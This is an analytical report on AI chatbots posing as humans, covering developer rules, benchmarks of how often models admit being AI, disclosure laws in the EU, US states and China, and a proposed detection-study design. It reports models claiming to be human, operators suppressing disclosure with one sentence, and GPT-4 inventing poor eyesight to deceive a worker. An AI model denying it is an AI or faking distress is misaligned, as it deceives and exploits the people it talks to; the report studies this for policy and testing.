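| Would the rule permit this bot? | No passing as human | No denying it when asked | No vulnerable-seeming personas | No harmful deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient for students who know it is an AI | Yes | Yes | Only with an exception for training | Yes |
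| Old man, hard of hearing, who wastes scammers' time | No | Until a scammer asks | No | Probably |
| Abuse survivor who argues with unsuspecting Reddit users | No | Until a user asks | No | Probably not |
| Healthy suitor who later asks for money | No | Until the victim asks | Yes | No |

A rule against posing only as vulnerable people would leave a serious gap, because models could still pose as suitors. It would not have covered the agent in Gressel and colleagues' simulated romance scam.

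The harm test gives the most sensible answers in the table, but a model often can't apply it. The model has only its instructions and the messages, so it can't check who is reading or what the operator's motives are. Anyone could get around an exception for research or training by lying to the model, as the Zurich researchers did about consent. The test works better for an ethics committee, a court or a company reviewing an account than for a model during a chat.

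### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic has published a rule similar to the one Gausen and colleagues propose, but stricter in one respect. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic's instruction that its model Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". A business can have Claude play an AI persona with another name, but can't have it deny being an AI to such a user.

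Under the same sentence, Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, even if they don't ask. Read literally, this already forbids Claude to pose as a sick stranger to someone who doesn't know it is an AI, so a special rule would add little. It is less clear how the sentence applies when a user asks Claude to draft a message and sends it to somebody else, because the user knows that an AI wrote it and the recipient isn't part of the conversation.

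The word "sincerely" allows for fiction, but applying it requires judgement. A user who requests a story with a human narrator and then asks the narrator whether it is human knows they are talking to an AI. The TaskRabbit worker is a harder case, because his question to GPT-4 included a laughing emoji. A cautious model would treat such a question as sincere, since answering a joke honestly does little harm, while lying in answer to a real question may do a lot.

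Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly relies on judgement of this kind and reserves fixed prohibitions for a few things. The aim is for Claude to understand the considerations well enough to work out suitable rules itself. Claude could therefore treat a persona's apparent suffering as a reason for extra care without a separate rule.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lets developers keep instructions secret but says that the assistant's identity is normally fine to share. In one example about confidential instructions, the assistant should refuse to answer rather than lie. The *Model Spec* treats lying as a last resort, for when nothing else would protect information the assistant has been told to keep confidential. By that reasoning, a developer could normally have the assistant decline to discuss what it is but not have it claim to be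 human.

The *Model Spec* leaves scams mainly to OpenAI's usage policies, because the harm depends on how people use what the model writes. The same plea for money from a sick relative could be a scam, a scene in a play or a true account.

OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

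As worded, the rules quoted here apply equally to a model posing as a frightened child and one posing as an accountant, because they depend on whether the other person is deceived or whether the model lies.

### How often models admit to being AI

Models follow such rules unevenly. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models whether they were human or AI, using 20 wordings of the question and 35 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times. With ordinary assistant instructions, most models admitted being AI almost every time. When the instructions only assigned a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. It fell further when the instructions also told them to stay in character. When told not to say they were AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time.

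*RealityTest* used questions that people had actually written and put them to 17 text models in 24 roles, such as a bank's customer service agent or a match on a dating app. The instructions described the role but said nothing about hiding or admitting what the model was. These are some of the estimated rates for direct questions:

| Model | Admitted being an AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
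| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| Grok 4 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 8% |

All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that a developer can change this behaviour a great deal between models.

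Across the whole evaluation, models admitted being AI in 45% of their answers, falsely claimed to be human in 35% and evaded the question in 20%.

How often models admitted being AI also depended on the setting. They admitted it 61% of the time as companions, where users already know, but only 23% of the time in financial scams and 17% in dating, where honesty matters most. If 31% of people ask a dating match directly whether it is an AI, and the match admits it 17% of the time, about 5% of people will ask and be told the truth. The real figure is probably lower, because fewer than 31% of people in the dating scenarios asked directly.

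How a person worded the question explained more of the variation in text (26%) than which model they asked (18%). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted being AI only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Someone who asks gently out of sympathy may get a different answer from someone who asks bluntly, though *RealityTest* doesn't report results by politeness.

Some models disclose that they are AIs without being asked directly. In the social media scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed this in response to 61% of personal questions, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large never did. Such disclosure could protect the many people who ask a stranger personal questions but not whether the stranger is a bot.

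An operator can easily suppress this honesty. When researchers added one sentence telling the three most forthcoming text models and the three most forthcoming speech models never to say they were AI, disclosure rates dropped to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to under 5%. Its other answers weren't necessarily lies, because the benchmark also counts evasive answers as failures, whereas Anthropic's rule forbids only denial and deception.

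The same model can behave very differently under different personas. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) under four professional personas and a neutral instruction. Each model answered four questions about how it had acquired its expertise and what its limits were, in 50 separate conversations per persona. Nobody asked whether it was an AI, but an honest account of its training would have made that clear.

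| Persona | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

One model playing a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Some models acknowledged being AI 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. The profession may not fully explain the gap, because the neurosurgeon's prompt also mentioned fame and 25 years of experience, while the adviser's was more modest. Larger models weren't reliably more honest than smaller ones.

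Diep then tried small changes to the neurosurgeon's instructions. Telling the models to prioritise honesty raised the rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling them to answer honestly if asked about their "true nature" raised it to 66.6%, although the effect varied widely and was negative for one model. Describing the task as roleplay lowered the rate to 12.4%, perhaps because it cued the models to stay in character.

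A general commitment to honesty may therefore not be enough, and models probably need a rule that specifically mentions AI status. Putting the rule in the prompt is not enough either. When Gausen and colleagues told models always to disclose that they were AI when asked, but also told them to hide it, the disclosure rate stayed below 25%. Developers would have to train models to give the rule priority over what an operator wants.

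None of these three studies compares vulnerable-seeming characters with others, so we don't know whether a model playing a sick child is more or less likely to admit being an AI than one playing a surgeon. The differences between professions are large enough that developers shouldn't assume the answer.

### Objections to a special rule, and some replies

The evidence doesn't yet support a special rule against posing as vulnerable people on the grounds that such personas are harder to detect. The most successful persona in the published Turing tests was a healthy, careless 19-year-old, and the young girl in wartime Syria wasn't the hardest character to spot on the Mastodon server. A rule based on detectability would first have to cover personas of introverted young people who like video games.

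A special rule would also be easy to get around, because an operator can request a way of writing without naming a condition. Clumsy English was enough to make some judges think the chatbot Eugene Goostman was foreign. To prevent this, a model could refuse all requests for clumsy English, but it would then also refuse teachers who want examples of common mistakes.

Operators can avoid the rule by running an open-weight model. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which did about as well as real people in Jones and Bergen's tests when given a persona, is already available to download, and nobody can recall the copies. The rule could still be useful without stopping everyone, though, because many operators use whichever commercial service is most convenient, and those who switch have to do some work and may end up with a weaker model.

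The most troubling objection is that refusals could deny help to the people the rule is meant to protect. Someone who has had a stroke may dictate a few fragments and want a model to turn them into a first-person message to their landlord that mentions the stroke. A language learner may want help with a letter that still sounds like their own English. Either request can look like an attempt to impersonate a vulnerable person. The model can't check who is asking, and demanding medical proof would be worse than refusing.

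A narrower rule could avoid most of this harm by letting models draft messages for vulnerable people but not hold conversations on their own while posing as one. A stroke survivor who asks for a draft really has the condition, approves the message and answers for what it says, whereas an agent chatting as an invented stroke survivor has no such person behind it. A fraudster could still request drafts and paste them in one at a time, but would lose the main benefit of automation, which is saving labour.

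Supporters can also defend the rule on harm alone, whether or not these personas are hard to detect. A volunteer who spends an evening comforting a suicidal teenager loses that evening even if they later realise the teenager was an AI. They may also be slower to answer the next message, which could come from a real teenager. I think this is the strongest case for the rule, but it is also untested. The experiments with hidden bots studied detection, persuasion and teamwork, and did not measure whether meeting a fake sufferer makes people less willing to help a real one.

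The harm argument supports restricting what a model does with a persona more than banning the persona. The model shouldn't use invented suffering to get something from a person who hasn't agreed to the fiction. This rule would forbid the abuse survivor persona on Reddit and GPT-4's excuse about its eyesight, but allow simulated patients and novels. It would also forbid a scam-baiting model from posing as a deaf old man unless the developer made an exception. The developer should check the operator's account before making one, since anyone can claim a good purpose in a prompt.

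A milder option is for the model to say that it is an AI as soon as a stranger starts to offer it sympathy or help, before anyone asks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for harmful patterns in AI conversations, similarly faults an assistant that doesn't make clear it is an AI when a user expresses love, emotional dependence or a belief that the assistant is sentient, even if the user never asks. It also faults assistants for inventing a family or a childhood, unless the user requested the role-play.

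Unprompted disclosure would help people who are too polite to ask, without requiring models to refuse the stroke survivor or the novelist. But it would work only in models that disclose even when an operator tells them not to, and in the tests so far, a one-sentence instruction usually stopped even the models that disclosed most readily.

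## What disclosure laws require of a bot with a human persona

Because operators can easily override a model's honesty, a growing number of laws require disclosure. The European Union requires it for nearly every AI system that converses with people. American states have mostly regulated particular uses, such as sales, companionship and customer service. Some state laws apply only if the operator meant to deceive, or if the bot would fool a reasonable person.

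### The European duty to inform

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". Each person must get this information clearly and no later than their first interaction. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. An organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use is also a provider.

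The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the only grace period under Article 50 was for machine-readable marks in the output of existing systems. It ended on 2 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as informing someone that they are dealing with a bot. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the bot an "assistant". Riskier settings are likely to need periodic reminders, for example when users are children, elderly, disabled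 or in distress, or may become attached to a companion bot.

Under the guidelines, a system should also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about what it is. The second requirement may matter more, because many people who suspect a bot don't ask outright. An AI agent that deals with outsiders must also name the person or organisation it acts for.

A code of practice covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, but not the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI. Providers can choose how to inform them, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page.

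National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts is the limit.

### When a bot is "obvious"

Providers needn't disclose the use of AI if it is obvious, given the circumstances, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The phrase comes from consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. A provider first works out who is likely to meet the system, including people the system wasn't meant for, and then asks whether an average member of that audience would recognise the AI.

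The European Commission reads the exception as covering only cases where "there is almost no doubt left". People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. The exception covers a coding tool that only professional developers can use, or a character in a single-player video game, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose answers customers might attribute to staff. If the public can reach the system and the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities for whom the AI is less obvious, the provider can't rely on the exception.

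A persona affects this assessment because the guidelines list writing and speech patterns, tone of voice and a human profile picture among the relevant factors. But a bot may fail it even without a persona. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time without a persona and 73% of the time with one. Both rates leave enough doubt that, under the Commission's reading, both versions would have to disclose that they are AI.

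### Investigators, researchers and simpler machines

The duty doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The guidelines give an undercover AI agent as an example, so European police could use a decoy that poses as a child if national law allows it and protects other people's rights. Other public authorities may qualify too. Private organisations aren't mentioned, so an EU phone company that copied Daisy, O2's scam-baiting grandmother, couldn't safely assume that its good purpose exempts it. The exception doesn't cover systems that the public uses to report crimes.

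Researchers have a separate exemption for systems developed and used solely for science. The European Commission gives an example that is almost exactly a Turing test, in which researchers studying whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human don't have to tell them they are hearing an AI. Research ethics and data protection rules still apply, so the exemption would not have settled the dispute over the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

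Lenny, the set of recordings of an old man, would probably fall outside the duty for a different reason. The Act's definition of an AI system leaves out simple automated replies, so the recordings would need no notice even though a telemarketer may spend ten minutes talking to them. A language model playing the same old man would need one.

The duty also applies only when someone interacts directly with an AI. If a person properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it as their own message, the recipient is dealing with that person. A stroke survivor who uses a model to write to a landlord therefore doesn't have to label the message. But a company can't avoid the duty just because an employee could have intervened.

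### California's intent test and reasonable-person tests

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, passed in 2018 and in effect since 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The ban applies only if the bot's user also intends to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication and is trying to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that they are using a bot are not liable.

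Individuals can't sue under this law, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that regulators and plaintiffs may try to use the state's unfair competition law instead. In 2025 legislators considered widening the law to cover bots that a reasonable person could take for human. The bill, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), passed the Assembly but stalled in committee that August.

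California's newer laws use the reasonable-person test for narrower groups of bots. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If the bot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and remind the user at least every three hours. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

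A California law on customer service followed in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). It applies to large private businesses, with a revenue threshold of $500 million. These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if it would mislead a reasonable person. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $10,000, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). New California statutes normally take effect the following January.

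| Law | Who must disclose | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Provider of the system | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California bot law | Anyone using a bot to deceive people for sales or votes | No set time, but disclosure prevents liability | None in the section itself |
| California companion law | Operator of the chatbot platform | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, then every three hours | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
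| California customer service law | Large private businesses | If a reasonable person would be misled | Up to $10,000 |

Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the companion law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies disclose even if they expect most customers to recognise the bot. The bot's persona could determine the result of that test. A bot that fools 73% of people would surely mislead a reasonable person, but if it fools 36%, a company could argue that reasonable people notice and that those who don't are careless. The same model might then need a notice when it plays a teenager but not when it has no particular persona.

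### Other American rules, and China's

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion bots, all of which require disclosure. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York, California and Hawaii as the states where they are already in force. The other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law, which starts on 1 January, goes furthest. It requires providers to prevent a bot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid that claim only to minors.

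States also differ in how often they require reminders. A June 2026 map in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows some states requiring them every three hours and others every hour for minors. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as states with chatbot laws that aren't limited to companions.

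Federal rules cover some calls made with AI voices but don't create a general duty to disclose that a bot is a bot. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers generally need prior consent and must say who is responsible for the call. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The ruling doesn't require callers to disclose that the voice is artificial. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, courts hearing these lawsuits don't have to accept the agency's reading of the law.

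The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a government body or a business, including a non-profit organisation. A bot that falsely claims to work for a real hospital would break the rule, but one that poses as an invented patient and claims no such connection would not. In 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to posing as individuals, real or fictitious, which would cover invented patients.

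China relies more on labels. Since January 2023, its rules on synthetic content have required providers to conspicuously label services that imitate human conversation if they could confuse the public. Measures in force since September 2025 add detailed requirements for visible labels and hidden marks in files. Penalties come from existing laws. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

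### Which personas the laws single out

None of the disclosure duties above has a separate provision for a bot that poses as a child, a patient or someone in distress. They protect vulnerable users, whatever character the bot plays. In California, a companion bot must remind a known minor every three hours that it is not human, even if it poses as a confident banker. A companion bot that poses as a frightened child doesn't have to disclose more to an adult than any other equally convincing one.

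Some laws have become stricter about young users since the first companion laws passed. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's law of that name, signed on 10 September 2026, makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. New York followed on 28 October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it restricts twelve kinds of behaviour towards minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships.

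When legislators do single out personas, they mostly choose ones that people trust. According to Tobey and colleagues, several companion laws forbid bots to pose as mental health professionals, and Colorado's also covers other health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. These laws address the risk that a user will follow bad advice from a bot posing as a therapist, but not the risk that a user will give money or comfort to one posing as a patient. China's draft rules came closer to covering the second risk, since they would have barred services from simulating the relatives of elderly users.

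### A charity's agent that poses as a teenager

Suppose a charity for homeless young people builds an agent that messages strangers on a social network. The agent poses as a distressed 16-year-old, writes in imperfect English and asks for a donation towards a hostel bed. Nothing in the profile or the messages mentions AI.

In the EU, the charity is the provider because it built the agent for its own use. The agent interacts directly with people, so the charity's duty to disclose depends on whether it is obvious to them that they are dealing with an AI. The strangers are ordinary members of the public, probably including some children and elderly people. The messages seem to come from a struggling human, and many readers would attribute an odd sentence to the teenager's English or distress. The charity therefore has to disclose in the first message that the sender is an AI acting for the charity,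 and again if somebody asks or seems confused.

Adding a photograph or a voice brings in another duty, because anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must disclose it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page says the term can cover realistic images or audio of people who could plausibly exist. A generated portrait of the invented teenager would probably count if it looked authentic. The text of a private chat doesn't count, however much it sounds like a real teenager.

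If the charity buys the agent from a software company instead, that company must build in the notice. It is less clear who is responsible if the charity then writes instructions that suppress the notice. Under the guidelines, an organisation becomes a new provider if it modifies a system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. They don't specify whether a persona prompt is enough of a modification.

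California's 2018 law probably wouldn't apply to the charity, even if the charity had set out to mislead people, because a donation buys no goods or services and influences no vote. Schwartz (2019) concluded in a commentary that bots with a public-service purpose were "largely unaffected" for this reason. The newer laws probably don't apply either, because the agent is neither a companion nor the customer service bot of a very large business. A false story told to raise money may still break the laws on fraud or charity appeals, but those laws would apply equally to a human author.

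If the agent sells something, such as tickets to a benefit concert, the case depends on intent. An internal memo stating that buyers must believe the teenager is real would be strong evidence of an intent to mislead. If the charity had told the agent only to sell tickets, and the agent invented the teenager on its own, as GPT-4 apparently invented its poor eyesight, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended the deception. If a real teenager had lived through the events in the story and agreed to the campaign, the charity could also argue that it deceived buyers about the sender but not about the content.

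| What the agent does | EU AI Act | California's 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a donation without disclosing | Breach | Probably no breach |
| Sells tickets without disclosing, and a memo shows the aim was to deceive | Breach | Probably a breach |
| Sells tickets without disclosing, having invented the teenager itself | Breach | Unclear, as intent is hard to prove |
| States clearly in its first message that it is an AI acting for the charity | Probably complies | Not liable |

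The charity in the last row can keep its teenage persona, because neither law forbids an agent from saying that it is an AI and then telling a sad story in the first person and in broken English. An agent that complies with Article 50 could still be unlawful, though, because the AI Act separately prohibits some forms of manipulation.

### What disclosure changes

A 2019 experiment shows why a company might prefer not to disclose that it uses a bot. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when customers didn't know it was a bot. When it told them at the start of the call, its sales fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later reduced the loss, but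 customers who find out only after deciding to buy can't consider it in their decision. The calls were highly structured and the technology is old, so the 80% figure may not apply to current models.

*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), which is closer to the fundraising example, found that people's beliefs about whether a chatbot is human can matter more than its label. Shi, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 790 people to donate to a charity, using a name that either did or didn't identify it as a bot. People who thought it was human were more likely to donate. But researchers can't randomly assign beliefs, so generous people may have been more inclined to think the chatbot was human.

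Labels don't always reduce a message's influence. In a 2025 experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written them, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing. More than nine in ten people given a label believed it, yet the arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups. The teenager's plea, by contrast, depends on a real teenager needing a bed. Disclosure should therefore reduce a bot's influence more when it asks for sympathy than when it argues about policy.

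All of this assumes that people notice the disclosure, which research on advertising gives reason to doubt. In an experiment by Wojdynski and Evans (2016), only 17 of 242 people recognised a labelled, article-style advertisement as advertising. The label's wording and position affected recognition. A general warning may achieve even less than a label, as the consent form did in the Thanksgiving discussions by Chakraborty and colleagues. The guidelines reject general statements such as "Services on this website use AI" and warn that too many notices can lead people to ignore them. None of these studies tested whether people remember a notice after a long, moving conversation with a character who seems to be suffering.

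### Should convincing personas face stricter duties?

One proposal would require stronger disclosure when a persona makes a bot harder to recognise. For example, the bot might have to repeat the notice in every message or include "AI" in its name.

The best argument for the proposal concerns enforcement. Authorities depend partly on complaints, and people don't complain about a bot they took for a human, so a persona that nobody suspects keeps the chance of a fine low. If, to use invented figures, the charity's agent contacts 10,000 Europeans and 2% give €50, it raises €10,000. If disclosure cut donations by 80%, as it cut sales in 2019, the charity would raise only €2,000, so it gains €8,000 by not disclosing. For a small organisation with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum fine is €60,000. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of getting the maximum fine is above 13%.

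But a label doesn't help with this problem if the operator leaves it off. A charity that ignores the existing duty would ignore a stricter one, and so would criminals. Stricter rules would mostly burden operators who already comply. Regulators would find more of those who don't by running unannounced tests or getting access to operators' records.

Defining the personas would also be difficult. A list of vulnerable traits would have the same gaps as a rule requiring models to refuse such personas. A legislator who relied on measured detection instead would have to choose the measure. Researchers have good reason to separate response bias (a tendency to answer "human") from sensitivity (the ability to tell bots from humans), but a donor is misled either way, so the legislator should probably use how many people take the bot for human.

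The objection that a uniform disclosure duty already covers bots with human personas is persuasive in the EU, where a bot with a convincing persona can't skip disclosure on the grounds that it is obviously a bot, and a confused user is entitled to another notice. The objection is much weaker in California, where the charity's appeal for donations probably falls outside every bot law described here. Extending the basic disclosure duty to donation requests would protect more people there than a special rule for personas. If legislators want a stricter rule too, they could require a reminder whenever a bot asks a stranger for money or personal help. That would cover both the distressed teenager and the healthy suitor personas without requiring anyone to decide which seems more vulnerable.

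## How to test detectability persona by persona

A model can admit to being an AI every time someone asks and still be very hard to recognise as one, since many people never ask. Developers and government institutes have published tests of whether models admit it. Testing whether people can recognise a model takes human judges, and a lot of them, because the answer depends on the persona.

### What current evaluations measure

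Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes two tests in which Anthropic told the model to stay in character as a named human professional in a field such as fertility counselling or asylum law. In the first, users asked, usually directly, whether they were talking to a human, and both versions told the truth in 99% of cases. That test had become too easy, so Anthropic added a harder one with firmer instructions and less direct questions, such as asking the professional to verify their credentials or meet in person. Fable 5 then disclosed that it was an AI 59% of the time and Mythos 5 58%, while four other Claude models ranged from 48% to 71%.

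None of the evaluations listed in the card, which runs to over 300 pages, has people trying to tell the model from a human. The UK AI Security Institute has built two disclosure tests, the one by Gausen and colleagues and *RealityTest*, but both measure only what a model says about itself. Developers may run detection tests that they don't publish. Cost is a plausible reason for the lack of published ones. Software can question a model and grade its answers, as it did for more than 1.7 million answers in *RealityTest*, but a detection test needs a person for every verdict.

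The best published detection scores therefore come from academic work, above all Jones and Bergen's. Their 73% for GPT-4.5 came from a persona that had won a small pilot, and their 36% came from using no persona. Someone who tried fifty personas might find one that is harder to detect, so the 73% can't be treated as the worst case. Operators also choose a character to suit their purpose, so neither figure is typical. A helpline that wants to know how often its volunteers would miss a bot posing as a distressed teenager would learn little from either figure.

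### Separating the claim from the writing

To test whether posing as a language learner makes a bot harder to detect, a team can switch a persona's stated identity, style and limits on knowledge on or off separately, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 personas. One says it is a learner but writes fluently and knows as much as most adults. Another makes a learner's mistakes but never mentions its background. The baseline is a healthy native speaker who writes casually. Limiting only the baseline's knowledge gives a persona close to the careless 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's test, so the design includes the kind of persona that a vulnerable-seeming one has to outperform.

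All eight personas should run on the same model with the same settings and reply delays. They should also share the same background facts, such as a home town and a job, so that no persona contradicts itself more than another. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar structure to simulate people who use AI agents. Its prompts kept identity, writing style and background facts separate, and the fixed facts contributed more than any other single component. It described style through settings such as message length and formality, because sample sentences made the simulated users too alike.

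Several people should each write a version of every persona. With only one version, the effect of a lucky phrase in the prompt could look like an effect of the trait. The team should also test an open-weight model, since nobody can withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

Illness, youth and distress would each need their own set of personas. Testing all four traits against a shared baseline would take 29 personas, so it makes sense to start with one trait.

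### Real people as controls

Each persona needs a matched human control. The controls must be as free to talk about themselves as the bot is, which the real people in the Eugene Goostman contests were not. For the learner personas, the team could recruit both struggling and fluent learners, and ask a random half of each group to mention that they are learning the language. That would separate the effect of saying one is a learner from the effect of writing like one, for real people as well as bots. The controls wouldn't cover limited knowledge, because researchers can't assign real people to know less.

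These invented results show why the test needs both bots and controls:

| Persona (invented figures) | Bots judged human | Matched humans judged human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Says it is a learner, writes fluently | 60% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Writes like a learner, doesn't say so | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.52 |

In the first column of percentages, the claim and the style each help the bot by ten points. But the claim only makes judges more willing to believe everyone, and they can still tell bots from real learners, whereas the style removes that ability. Reporting only how many bots judges caught would hide this difference, so the test should report sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) for every persona. Judges should also rate their confidence so the team can check the assumptions behind d'.

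The controls should include dozens of people with each trait, not three, as in PARRY's transcript test.

### Which judges, for how long, and with what warning

Half the judges should know the group well, either because they share the trait or work with people who do. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier study in which acquaintances of a particular person detected imitations of that person much more often than strangers did. If the same holds for groups, averaging the two kinds of judges' results would hide a persona that fools only outsiders.

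The team should randomly assign conversations to last, say, 5 or 30 minutes. In Jones and Bergen's transcripts, Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between the number of turns and how well people or software could identify the human. But every game had the same time limit, so more turns meant faster typing rather than a longer conversation. An excuse that works for 5 minutes may stop working after 30, and only assigned lengths can test that. Judges in the long conversations shouldn't give a verdict halfway through, because being asked for one would make them more suspicious afterwards.

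Some judges should know that they may be talking to a bot, and others should not. All warned judges should be told the same thing about how common bots are, since that affects how readily they say "machine". Unwarned judges can be told that the study is about conversation and asked afterwards whether their partner was human, with "not sure" as an option. Each of them can give only one usable verdict, because being asked alerts them to the possibility of bots. Collecting about 3,100 verdicts therefore takes about 3,100 unwarned judges, compared with 390 warned judges who have eight conversations each.

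### How many conversations

The number of conversations depends on how small a difference the test should be able to detect. Suppose judges take one persona for human 50% of the time and another 60%. A study that uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs, for each persona:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 388 conversations per persona. Testing eight personas therefore takes about 3,100 conversations, three times the 1,023 games in Jones and Bergen's main test. Detecting a five-point difference, half as large, would take four times as many.

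Crossing the features makes better use of these conversations than testing eight unrelated characters would. Four of the eight personas claim to be learners and four don't, which gives two groups of about 1,560 conversations each, enough to detect an average effect of five points from the claim. The same applies to style and limited knowledge.

The comparison with matched humans requires more conversations. If a learner's style raises a bot's judged-human rate by ten points, the team needs to know whether it raises the rate for real people by as much. The answer depends on four estimated percentages instead of two, so each group needs about twice as many conversations, or 780. One comparison, with two bot personas and two groups of humans, would use all 3,100.

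These numbers are minimums. Eight personas form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally convincing, one or two pairs would still differ "significantly" by chance, on average. Correcting for that roughly doubles the required sample again. Verdicts from the same judge or on the same control also resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent verdicts.

Small studies can't settle which personas are hardest to detect. Wellyanto and colleagues found that judges in their game preferred an AI impersonator to a human one in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and they say their study could detect only large effects.

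Larger studies are feasible. Harvard D3 describes one with 72,191 Turing-like tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, though its judges assessed finished responses instead of holding conversations. The Human or Not game produced over 10 million chats in its first month, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). A game that size could collect enough chats for this design in an afternoon if it assigned personas at random and published results for each, but it would still lack matched controls and long conversations.

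### A companion test of disclosure

A persona that people can't recognise as an AI is less dangerous if the model drops it when someone sincerely asks. A disclosure test should therefore check whether the model does this for each of the same eight personas. One user asks whether they are talking to an AI in the first few messages. Another asks after the model has stayed in character for 20 exchanges. A third asks while upset, for example after the character has described an illness and the user has offered to help.

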